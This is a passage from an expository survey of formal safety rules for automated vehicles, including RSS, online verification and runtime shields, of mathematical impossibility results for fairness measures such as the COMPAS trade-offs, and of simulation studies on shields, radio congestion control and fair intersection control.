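The drawback of a higher braking value is that the car must then brake that hard whenever a situation becomes dangerous, which it may be unable to do on a wet road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values should vary with road conditions and between human and robotic drivers, and argue that regulators should set them.

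Hasuo describes how to use the same rules for enforcement. A complex controller drives the car most of the time, while a decision module checks the safe distances. When a distance is about to become unsafe, the module hands control to a simpler controller that carries out the proper response, and it can hand control back once the distance is safe again. This is in effect a post-shield, but engineers derive it from a formula instead of solving a safety game. Each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, though, and the complex controller drives without this safeguard in situations that have no rule.

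### A world in which everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur if all road users make the proper response. Two cars in a safe situation cannot collide, because a dangerous situation always comes before a collision. When the situation becomes dangerous, the cars are still far enough apart for the proper response to work, so they either return to a safe situation or stop before they touch. The same argument applies again from each new safe moment, so it covers the whole journey.

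Checking cars in pairs also keeps the calculation small. On an ordinary road, it avoids conflicts between separate shields because RSS never requires a car to speed up. Each neighbour sets only an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. According to the Mobileye researchers, this would no longer hold if the front car had a duty to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind.

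Blocked views make it harder to assign fault. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway, and the second car hides a third that is standing still further ahead. The second car swerves around the stationary car at the last moment, and the first car hits it. The first car is not responsible, because its driver could not see the stationary car and RSS permits drivers to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. The second car broke the rules but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that no one may be clearly responsible for such an accident.

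The rules could have closed this gap by requiring drivers to allow for a stationary car hidden behind every vehicle. At 30 m/s, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s², drivers would have to stay at least 45 metres back, and motorway drivers often leave much less. The no-collision theorem still holds, because it applies only when nobody breaches the rules, and the second car's swerve was a breach. But people do swerve late on real roads, and the rules can then leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible.

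### What later formalisations found

Hasuo distinguishes two claims about each rule. The first, that the proper response prevents collisions if it starts from a safe distance, is a theorem because every term in it has a mathematical definition. The second is that a car making the proper response also respects the five common-sense rules. Hasuo argues for this but says it is not a theorem in a rigorous sense, because the five rules have no formal definition. The argument is still useful for explaining a decision to the public or assigning liability, but whether a car that obeyed the formula drove responsibly remains a matter of judgement.

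Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, tried to state the common-sense rules in deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions. They judged the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding other people's accidents too vague to formalise. The 2017 paper does define an evasive manoeuvre mathematically, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas worked from the rules as stated in words. Even "do not hit someone from behind" could require a car either to guarantee that no such collision happens or only to avoid causing one deliberately. No single action can guarantee this over a long stretch of road, so a car would keep violating the stricter reading however well it drove. Under the right-of-way rule, everyone could wait forever if drivers may only receive the right of way and nobody has to give it.

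They also argue that RSS lets a car contribute to accidents between other cars. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the car behind it brake too, until a third car hits the second. RSS checks a car's conduct only towards each neighbour separately, so it does not require the first car to allow for that risk. The passages they cite are about how to compute a response to several cars, and do not expressly permit such driving. The criticism still has force, because RSS assigns responsibility to the cars that collide, as the late swerve on the motorway shows.

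A third difficulty is determining when the danger began. Responsibility depends on what each car did after that moment, which Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, call the blame time. Under the original definitions, each car knows the exact current speed of the others, but real sensor readings arrive late. With delays, two cars can calculate different blame times for the same accident, and it isn't obvious that every accident has one. The benchmark therefore includes the open problem of proving or disproving that every accident has at least one responsible party. If this is false, two cars could each comply with the rules according to their own readings and still collide.

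Roohi and colleagues also argue informally that the original distances are too short when readings are late. *Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026)* address a related problem in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Some cars send part of their computing to outside machines over a wireless link, which makes their response slower and less predictable. The paper's method allows this only while the traffic situation would remain safe with the longer response time. In the example with weaker braking, raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the minimum gap from 43 to 63 metres, so a car following at 50 metres would have to do its computing on board.

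None of the nine automatic tools that Roohi and colleagues examined could even express their problems. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) instead used the theorem prover KeYmaera X in *Slow Down, Move Over* to check the rules for motion along the road. Their proof for one car following another relies on the fact that, at every moment, if the rear car braked at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. They also proved that with any gap shorter than the required distance, some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a crash. The formula therefore adds no extra margin, so anyone who finds 43 metres excessive has to dispute the assumptions about braking and response.

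They then used ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the verified model and tested it in simulation on a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the rear car kept accelerating one step longer than it should have, early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash. The proofs do not cover sideways movement, which is harder because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping. The proofs also assume that readings are up to date, so the question about blame times remains open.

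Other researchers have extended the proofs to more situations. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the first formal framework for proving such rules at intersections. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses a logic in which each statement combines a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a goal and a safety requirement that holds throughout. Engineers can use it to prove both that a car reaches a chosen stopping place and that it hits nothing on the way. A car that merely brakes in its lane would satisfy the safety requirement without reaching that goal.

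### Checking each manoeuvre against lawful behaviour

RSS needs a rule for each type of situation. Another approach checks each manoeuvre during the drive, in the traffic the car actually encounters. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

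Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes how a car can verify its path as it drives. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. A second program calculates every place those road users could lawfully reach at each future moment. It then finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of those places, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may drive the first part of the proposed path only if this manoeuvre exists. Meanwhile, the program tries to verify the next path. If it cannot, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has.

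In tests on critical city situations recorded in real traffic, Pek and colleagues found that the car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) also reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series, some of them with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. These results support the claim that the method runs fast enough and works with poor planners. The claim that it could drastically reduce accidents is an extrapolation, partly because recorded drivers cannot react to what the car does. *SanDRA* (2025) applied the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model.

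Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method has a similar weakness: Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* notes that it works only if human drivers drive legally. The method can predict a wider range of behaviour for a road user who is already misbehaving, which helps with a speeding car but not with a driver who suddenly runs a red light. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, points out that in dense traffic a car that expected everyone to try to hit it would predict a collision every few seconds.

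### Blame and harm

Critics can object that such rules protect manufacturers from blame more than they protect the public from harm. Several researchers present protection from blame as an advantage. Hasuo says that unclear responsibility exposes manufacturers to unexpected liabilities, and that RSS would clarify who is responsible. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff translate part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into logic, reasoning that a car which provably obeys the rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. Pek and Althoff say one benefit of their method is being able to show, after a crash, that somebody else broke the law.

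RSS's treatment of pedestrians strengthens the objection. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run into the road. But children do run into the road, and a careful human driver might slow down near a school even with the right of way.

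The main reply is that no rule can protect a car from everything others might do unless the car stays parked. RSS still requires the manufacturer's car to keep its distance, give way to people already in the road, and try to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault. If everybody obeyed the rules, nobody would be hurt in a collision.

This reply rebuts the charge that the rules only shift blame, but it doesn't show that the rules reduce injuries in traffic where people make mistakes. The duty to avoid other people's accidents begins only once a situation is dangerous, so it would not make the car slow down before the pedestrian steps out. The theorem about universal compliance does not apply once somebody breaks a rule.

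How well the rules protect the public also depends on their parameter values. A manufacturer that chose its own braking value could shorten the gap its cars must keep from 43 metres to 14 and escape blame for crashes at following distances between the two, although a court need not accept its choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the value instead, which would remove that conflict of interest. Regulators would still need evidence of how many people are hurt under each setting, which the proofs cannot provide.

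## Proofs that safety and fairness rules can exclude each other

A car can obey the RSS limits for all its neighbours at once because each one only caps the car's acceleration. Some other rules conflict with each other, and proofs show that no system can satisfy them all. The best-known examples concern competing definitions of fairness.

### Equal precision and equal error rates

These proofs arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true, and that a label equally reliable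 for both groups must produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Her argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate p is the share of people who reoffend. Precision v is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses.

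In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision (below 1) and the same false negative rate (also below 1), but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate 0.2 in both groups:

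| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders per 1,000 people | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group B. Developers can remove this inequality only by creating another. If they raise B's false positive rate to 0.20 to match A's, the tool wrongly flags 160 people in B and its precision there drops to 0.5. If they instead lower A's rate to 0.05 and keep the precision at 0.8, the tool can correctly flag only 100 people in A, so it misses 80% of the reoffenders there. Base rates of reoffending also differed in the COMPAS data, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

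Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They required calibration, which means that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also required non-reoffenders to have the same average score x in both groups, and reoffenders the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

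(1 − p)x + py = p.

For a base rate of 0.5 this simplifies to x = 1 − y, and for 0.2 to 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. The conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and this applies to human judges as well as software. Calibration also rules out demographic parity in the scores, because the groups' average scores would be 0.5 and 0.2.

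*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out another exception to Chouldechova's version. A tool with no false positives has a precision of 1 in both groups, so it can have equal error rates even if it misses some reoffenders. It would still fail Kleinberg and colleagues' test, because if it missed 20% of reoffenders in each group above, 17% of the unflagged people in A would reoffend but only 5% of those in B.

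One response is to stop requiring equal error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness, because applying the same risk threshold to everyone produces different rates whenever base rates differ. It describes a case where the rates are equal only because the scores for black defendants are barely better than random. That is a good reason not to pursue equal rates regardless of the consequences, but someone in group A who doesn't reoffend still faces four times the risk of a wrong label. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and her identity doesn't determine which measure to give up.

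Fairness rules can also exclude each other outside risk scoring. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that ways of comparing how much each group benefits from a resource can be incompatible if they scale the benefits differently.

### How far small tolerances help

Bell, Bynum and colleagues reply in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that many tools can satisfy all the measures if small differences are acceptable. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which prediction must become nearly perfect or base rates nearly equal as the tolerance approaches zero. That version doesn't establish how much a tolerance of, say, five percentage points allows.

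The example above gives some support to the reply. Suppose group B's rates stay fixed and each of A's rates may differ from B's by up to 0.05. Raising A's precision to 0.85 and its false negative rate to 0.25 lowers its false positive rate to 0.13, which is still 0.08 above B's. With a tolerance of 0.07, all three rates can fall within the limit. But some tools pass only because they identify few reoffenders. With a precision of 0.8, a tool that misses 80% of reoffenders in both groups has false positive rates of 0.05 for A and 0.0125 for B, which are within 0.05 of each other.

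Bell and colleagues also give a formula for how much room there is. With a tolerance γ and a difference ε between base rates, the share of possible error-rate combinations that are acceptable is

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.3 this is 56%. However, the formula uses overall accuracy instead of precision, which removes most of the difficulty. If both error rates are 0.2 in both groups, accuracy is by definition 80% in each, whatever the base rates, so no tolerance is needed. Precision would still be 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The 56% is therefore not evidence about the original conflict. Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision and counted solutions by computer.

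Their experiments are better evidence. For each of 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a sensitive attribute from five real datasets, they searched for a selection of people that had similar error rates and precision across groups without lowering overall precision. The search failed in only three cases. One was a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4% for female students and 11% for male students. The search succeeded for travel times in New York, although base rates there had a wider range, from 49% to 69% across racial groups. Chouldechova's identity may explain this because it depends on the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The higher odds are 2.7 times the lower in the exam data and 2.4 times in the travel data.

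The search used the true outcomes, which a real tool would have to predict, so it shows that a fair selection exists but not that anyone can find it in advance. Some of the selections would also be of little use. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the condition, solutions existed only when the program selected 5% to 10% of patients. Precision was at most 70%, so such a selection would miss nearly nine in ten people with the condition.

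### When a safety rule meets a fairness limit

In Cano Córdoba's framework, a rule is a set of permitted traces, and two rules, such as a safety rule and a fairness rule, are compatible only if some trace belongs to both sets. The hiring cases below are illustrations constructed from his definitions, not published results.

Suppose a bus company receives four applications, two from group A and two from group B. A safety rule forbids hiring anyone who fails an eyesight test, and both applicants from A fail. A fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' hiring rates to 0.2. There are 16 possible sequences of decisions. The safety rule permits the four that reject both applicants from A. With two people per group, each rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so the fairness rule permits the six sequences in which the company hires equal numbers from each group. The company can satisfy both rules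 only by rejecting all four applicants.

If the company must also hire at least one driver, no solution remains, and a better shield or classifier would not help.

Fairness rules by themselves don't cause this problem. Cano Córdoba proves that a fairness shield for a fixed number of decisions always exists for measures such as demographic parity, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone gives a gap of zero. But a safety rule that forces some rejections removes the first option, and one that also forces some acceptances removes the second. Suppose a hospital's safety rules require it to refuse a risky treatment to 70% of the patients in A and to give it to 60% of those in B. The rate in A is then at most 0.3 and the rate in B at least 0.6, so a limit of 0.2 is impossible. In general, if safety forces the rejection of a share r of one group and the acceptance of a share s of the other,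 parity within κ requires

r + s ≤ 1 + κ.

Whether the safety and fairness rules conflict also depends on the fairness measure. Under equal opportunity, the company only has to compare qualified applicants. If good eyesight is part of being qualified, neither applicant from A counts, and the company can hire both from B. That is reasonable only if the test measures the ability to drive a bus.

Conflicts are harder to avoid when decisions are made one at a time. Suppose the company knows only that four people will apply. It accepts the first, who is from B and has good eyesight. The second is from A and fails the test. If the other two are also from A, the acceptance rate for A can be at most 2/3, while the rate for B is 1, so the gap is at least 1/3. To guarantee both rules whoever applies, the company would have had to reject the first applicant.

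Cano Córdoba describes a similar effect that occurs without a safety rule. If the limit is very strict, a shield may have to treat a long run of applicants from one group identically in case the last applicant comes from the other group. He considers such uneven sequences rare in most applications. The effect also shrinks as the number of applicants grows, because one forced rejection among hundreds barely changes a group's rate.

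### Why two correct shields can fail together

Placing a safety shield and a fairness shield in series does not guarantee both properties, because the second shield can change the first one's output. Suppose the software recommends hiring all four applicants. If the fairness shield comes first, it changes nothing, because both groups' hiring rates are 1. The safety shield then rejects both applicants from A, and the gap between the rates becomes 1.

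In the opposite order, the fairness shield receives two rejections and two acceptances. It could restore parity by rejecting both applicants from B. However, Cano Córdoba's fairness shields look for the corrections with the lowest penalty, which reflects the software's confidence in each recommendation. If the software is very confident about the applicants from B, the shield accepts both from A instead, and the company hires two drivers with poor eyesight. Adding another safety shield at the end would only bring back the unfair result.

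The problem also remains if each shield lists the decisions it permits and the system chooses one that is on both lists. Suppose both shields are given the number of applicants from each group, which is two, and the applicants from B come first. Both lists include accepting them, so the system does. When the first applicant from A arrives, the fairness shield permits only acceptance and the safety shield permits only rejection. The mistake was accepting the first applicant from B, which neither shield's own rule gave grounds to block.

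To avoid this, engineers have to synthesise the shields together, as a single game. Each state would record how many people from each group have applied and how many the company has accepted, along with the current applicant's group and test result. The program would work backwards from the losing states, as in any safety game, and so would also delete the state that follows the first acceptance from B.

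*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) proves that a safety property is enforceable exactly when every state that doesn't violate it has at least one next step that doesn't violate it either. This test requires only one acceptable pair of input and output in each state. Engineers could adapt it to the combined rule, but because a company can't choose who applies, the adapted test would have to require an acceptable decision for every possible applicant.

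The eyesight rule adds little computation because it depends only on the current applicant. A rule that depends on earlier events, such as a car's movements, would multiply the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work for safety shields by building them in parallel from smaller models, but the models have to share information. A fairness shield built separately would at least need information about which applicants the safety shield might reject later.

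Fairness shields can also fail when a company uses them month after month. If no driver hired in any month failed the eyesight test, the same is true for the whole year, but parity doesn't carry over in this way. One of Cano Córdoba's constructions gives the following case, with five applicants a month and a limit of 1/6:

| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/6 |
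| Second month | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1/6 |
| Both months | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1/5 |

He proves that the limit does carry over if the number of applicants from each group is the same every month. Here a change of one person per group is enough to break it. Another solution is to keep both groups' monthly rates within a fixed band, such as 0.4 to 0.6, which keeps the overall rates in the band too. But this makes a conflict with safety more likely, because A's rate cannot reach 0.4 in a month when more than 60% of its applicants fail the eyesight test.

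### Ways to settle a conflict

When rules conflict, someone has to decide which gives way, and each method of deciding hides something from the people affected. Suppose ten people apply from each group, and four from A and eight from B pass the eyesight test. The company hires the four from A and has to decide how many to hire from B:

| Hired from B | Gap between rates | Applicants with good eyesight turned away |
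|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

With strict priority, a lower rule applies only among the options that higher rules allow. If the company ranks safety first, hiring every suitable driver second, and parity third, it hires all eight from B. The parity rule has no effect, but the company can still truthfully say that it has a parity rule. Applicants from A would not find out how often the other rules override that rule.

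Cano Córdoba's fairness shields enforce the limit on the gap strictly and keep the cost of corrections as low as that limit allows. If the company combined such a shield with the safety rule and set the limit at 0.2, it would hire six people from B and reject the two whose rejection has the lowest cost. Those two might receive the same letter as someone who failed the test, and the cost reflects the software's confidence, not how losing the job would affect them. Their rejection benefits nobody in A. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

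A weighted sum adds the harms together, for example by counting each suitable applicant turned away as 1 and each 0.1 of the gap as w. If w is 0.9, the company hires all eight from B, but if w is 1.1, it hires only four. A small change in w, which the applicants will probably never see, therefore decides whether four people get jobs. If unsafe hires are also a term in the sum, the company can accept one in return for a large enough reduction in the other harms.

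A Pareto front lists every option in which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. With the safety rule fixed, the table is the Pareto front for the gap and the number of people turned away. It shows the trade-off, but someone still has to choose a row, and it doesn't show which individuals would lose their jobs. Publishing the table and the chosen row would still give applicants more information than the other methods do, because in this case each of those only picks a row.

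### How often conflicts arise

An impossibility proof shows that a conflict must arise under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Kleinberg and colleagues say they did not set out to analyse which definitions fail in particular applications. Bell and colleagues' 32 cases provide some initial evidence for fairness measures, although their five datasets are not a representative sample of real decisions. For the bus company, whether those conditions occur would depend on how many people in each group fail the eyesight test, which the company could count from its own records.

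The conditions can also change. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, so a difference in base rates may partly reflect whom the police arrest. The identity holds for the recorded figures whether or not they are accurate. The bus company's conflict exists only while it must either accept or reject each applicant. If it let applicants retake the test with glasses and both of those from A passed, it could hire all four.

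## Driving simulations of safety enforcement and fair treatment

Researchers can use driving simulations to measure what the proofs do not establish, such as how often a shield interferes, how roughly the car drives, and who bears the risk when several people need the same piece of road.

### Shields that work with late readings

Cano Córdoba tested his delay-resilient shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with readings arriving up to 1.5 seconds late. He made CARLA's standard self-driving software drive more recklessly so that the shields would have something to correct. In one test, this car and another approach an intersection without signals, and the shield has to prevent a collision however the other driver brakes or accelerates. In the other test, the car approaches a crosswalk, and in the shield's model a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction every half second.

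The shielded car never collided at the intersection, whatever its starting position and speed. At the crosswalk it never broke the specification, which forbids only driving faster than 2 metres per second close to a pedestrian. Cano Córdoba doesn't give the number of runs or say how often the reckless software crashed without a shield. The results therefore show that the shields can work outside their own models, but not how many crashes they prevent.

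With current readings, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. Delayed readings made it step in earlier and switch on and off repeatedly, because it prepared for the worst case and then received readings showing that the worst case had not happened.

A simpler experiment measures how delay affects a shielded robot's performance. The robot collects treasures on a grid while a child chases it, and a shield keeps the two apart. Cano Córdoba averaged the results of 100 games of 2,000 steps each. With a pre-shield, which restricts the robot's options before it chooses, the robot collected 50.1 treasures when readings were current and 30.2 when they were three steps late. The number of interventions rose from 117 to 182. A post-shield that maximised robustness intervened less often, 91 times without delay and 122 times with it. The robot still collected fewer treasures,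 42.5 and 26.8, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much a shield reduces performance.

### A shield and an emergency brake in a car park

The valet parking experiment used Prescan, another driving simulator. A car drives itself through a car park to a parking space while pedestrians walk around. Its controller learned by trial and error to follow a planned path. A probabilistic shield overrides the pedals when a command carries too much risk of hitting someone, but does not change the steering. Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake, which acts when the expected time to a collision becomes too short.

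He generated 20 random configurations of pedestrians and ran each for 20 seconds with the emergency brake, with the shield, and with both. When both wanted to act, the emergency brake took priority. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the figures that vary most:

| | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
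| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Acceleration or braking (m/s²) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. It was 35% lower with the shield alone than with the emergency brake alone. The shield acts earlier, so the car can slow down more gently. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages and the car drove for less than seven minutes in total with each arrangement.

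Cano Córdoba says he left out collision counts because he designed every configuration to end in a collision unless a safety mechanism stepped in. The comparison therefore covers comfort and efficiency, and can't show that the shield, which tolerates some risk by design, prevents as many collisions as the emergency brake. Average distance to a pedestrian is a weak substitute for collision counts, because a car can keep a good average distance and still come dangerously close once. The table also omits how often the shield itself intervened.

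Adding the shield more than halved the use of the emergency brake. But the car used its brake pedal more with both mechanisms than with either one alone, and stayed further from its goal. Cano Córdoba suggests the combination may be too cautious. This is a milder version of the problem with separate safety and fairness shields in hiring.

### Equal shares of a radio channel

Fair treatment becomes an issue when several vehicles need the same limited resource, such as radio capacity. Connected cars can broadcast their position and speed, which lets them detect each other around corners that block a camera's view. If every car transmits without limit, the messages interfere. Congestion control prevents this by making cars transmit less often when the channel is busy, and it is designed to give them all an equal share.

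Joerer, Bloessl and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness Kills Safety*, argued that equal shares fail the cars that most need to communicate. They tested two schemes. Transmit Rate Control, part of a European standard, moves between sending intervals of 0.04, 0.5 and 1 second as the channel fills up. Dynamic Beaconing adjusts the interval continuously, using the formula

interval = 0.04 × (1 + rN) seconds,

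where N is the number of vehicles in range and r measures how far use of the channel exceeds a target of 25%. If the channel is busy 30% of the time, r is 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 0.2, and with 60 vehicles in range each car transmits every 0.52 seconds. If it is busy 50% of the time, r reaches its maximum of 1 and the interval grows to 2.44 seconds. A car about to crash has to wait as long as one in a traffic jam.

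The researchers simulated 250 pairs of cars approaching an intersection, with right-of-way rules switched off so that many would crash. They analysed the 175 approaches that ended in a crash, with at least 60 other transmitters nearby. Under Transmit Rate Control, about a quarter of the vehicles waited more than half a second for an update. Under Dynamic Beaconing, most updates came within 0.15 seconds, but some took more than a second.

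The remedy was to let cars in danger temporarily exceed their fair share of transmissions. Whenever a car receives a message, it calculates how likely each combination of accelerations by the two cars is, from full braking to full throttle, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a crash. If this total, the collision probability P, is above 5%, the car transmits at least 100 × P times a second. With P at 0.3, for example, it sends at least 30 messages a second. If it has received no messages recently, it calculates P for an imaginary car approaching at the same speed and distance. Cars not in danger keep to their limits, which frees capacity for the exceptions.

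With exceptions allowed, 99% of vehicles under Transmit Rate Control received an update at least every half second during the last three seconds before the crash. Under Dynamic Beaconing, just over 85% did. Dynamic Beaconing lets other cars fill the channel up to its target, so an endangered car with permission to transmit may still have to wait for a gap.

A larger follow-up, *Enabling Situation Awareness at Intersections for IVC Congestion Control Mechanisms* (2016), by Joerer, Bloessl and colleagues, simulated 480 approaches in each of three settings. It added a "cubic" exception, which raises the sending rate sooner. At a collision probability of 5%, the original linear exception gives five messages a second and the cubic one about 25. At 100% the linear exception gives 100 and the cubic one 68, so that averaged over this range of probabilities they load the channel equally. The table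 shows how many of the vehicles that went on to crash never waited more than 0.2 seconds for an update, measured between three and two seconds before the crash:

| Setting | Equal shares, Dynamic Beaconing | Equal shares, Transmit Rate Control | Linear exception | Cubic exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, 60 other transmitters | 42% | 5% | 95–98% | nearly 100% |
| Downtown, 20 other transmitters | 90% | 56% | 91% | over 99% |
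| Downtown, about 20 moving vehicles | about 95% | about 95% | slightly better | over 99% |

In the downtown setting with stationary transmitters, Transmit Rate Control got worse as the crash approached. In the final second, only 15% of cases met the 0.2-second limit. Buildings block signals between the two streets until a car is near the corner, and then the car has to share the channel with transmitters on both streets.

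The title of the 2014 paper overstates what either study measured. The researchers staged the crashes, and the simulated cars did not react to the messages they received, so the studies measured late information rather than deaths. A delay also matters more to a human driver than to an automated system. Joerer and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 seconds for warnings to human drivers, who need time to react, and at half a second for automated braking. In the rural setting, Transmit Rate Control with equal shares met the half-second limit for more than 98% of vehicles, while Dynamic Beaconing missed it for more than 24%. Equal sharing was therefore a problem mainly where the channel was crowded and the deadline was short.

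### Taking turns at an intersection

In *Fair and Safe*, Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion about automated cars at a four-way intersection. They cite the 2014 radio study as a warning that equal treatment can conflict with safety, and they handle the two separately. A central program decides many times a second which vehicle may follow its planned path. An onboard filter then corrects that vehicle's steering and acceleration to avoid the others.

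The central program first gives each vehicle i a payoff:

pᵢ = α₁rᵢ + α₂wᵢ + α₃uᵢ.

Here r is the share of the last 50 time steps in which the vehicle had control, w is how long it has been waiting, and u is how long ago it last had control. The weights α add up to 1. Shi and colleagues say that a low r should help a vehicle, which would require a negative α₁. The program then calculates a utility based on inequity aversion, the idea from behavioural economics that people dislike being worse off than others and, to a lesser degree, being better off:

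Uᵢ = pᵢ − β₁/(N − 1) × Σ max(pⱼ − pᵢ, 0) − β₂/(N − 1) × Σ max(pᵢ − pⱼ, 0) + δvᵢ.

N is the number of vehicles, and each sum runs over all the others. β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 0.5, so a vehicle loses more utility by being behind than by being ahead. The last term is a bonus for vehicles whose speed is far from the average, with δ set at 0.3. The vehicle with the highest utility gets control, but the program normally excludes any vehicle that has had control for at least half of the recent steps.

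Suppose three vehicles have payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and no speed bonus. The first vehicle's utility is 0.9 − 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.675, and the second and third vehicles' utilities are 0.3 and −0.375. The inequity terms widen the gaps but don't change the order. The order never changes without a speed bonus, because β₂ is less than 1, so a higher payoff always produces a higher utility. Inequity aversion can change who goes first only by changing how much the speed bonus matters. Most of the fairness must therefore come from the payoff, which rewards waiting, and the exclusion rule, which prevents one vehicle from keeping control.

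Shi and colleagues compared their controller with an all-way stop and with traffic lights on fixed timings. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when every vehicle has had control equally often. If one of two vehicles has had control three times and the other once, the index is (3 + 1)² / (2 × (3² + 1²)) = 0.8. In heavy traffic the controller scored about 0.95 and the all-way stop 0.84. There were no collisions in any test, with the new controller or the baselines.

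The distances between vehicles are less reassuring. The table gives results for traffic that comes mostly from two of the four roads:

| Traffic and baseline | Smallest gap (m), new / baseline | Near-miss count, new / baseline | Vehicles per hour, new / baseline | Average delay (s), new / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, all-way stop | 0.14 / 3.48 | 40 / 0 | 1,800 / 1,410 | 4.76 / 5.52 |
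| Heavy, all-way stop | 0.14 / 3.54 | 35 / 0 | 3,480 / 1,440 | 3.92 / 5.06 |
| Heavy, traffic lights | 0.27 / 1.02 | 42 / 28 | 3,480 / 2,400 | 4.06 / 7.12 |

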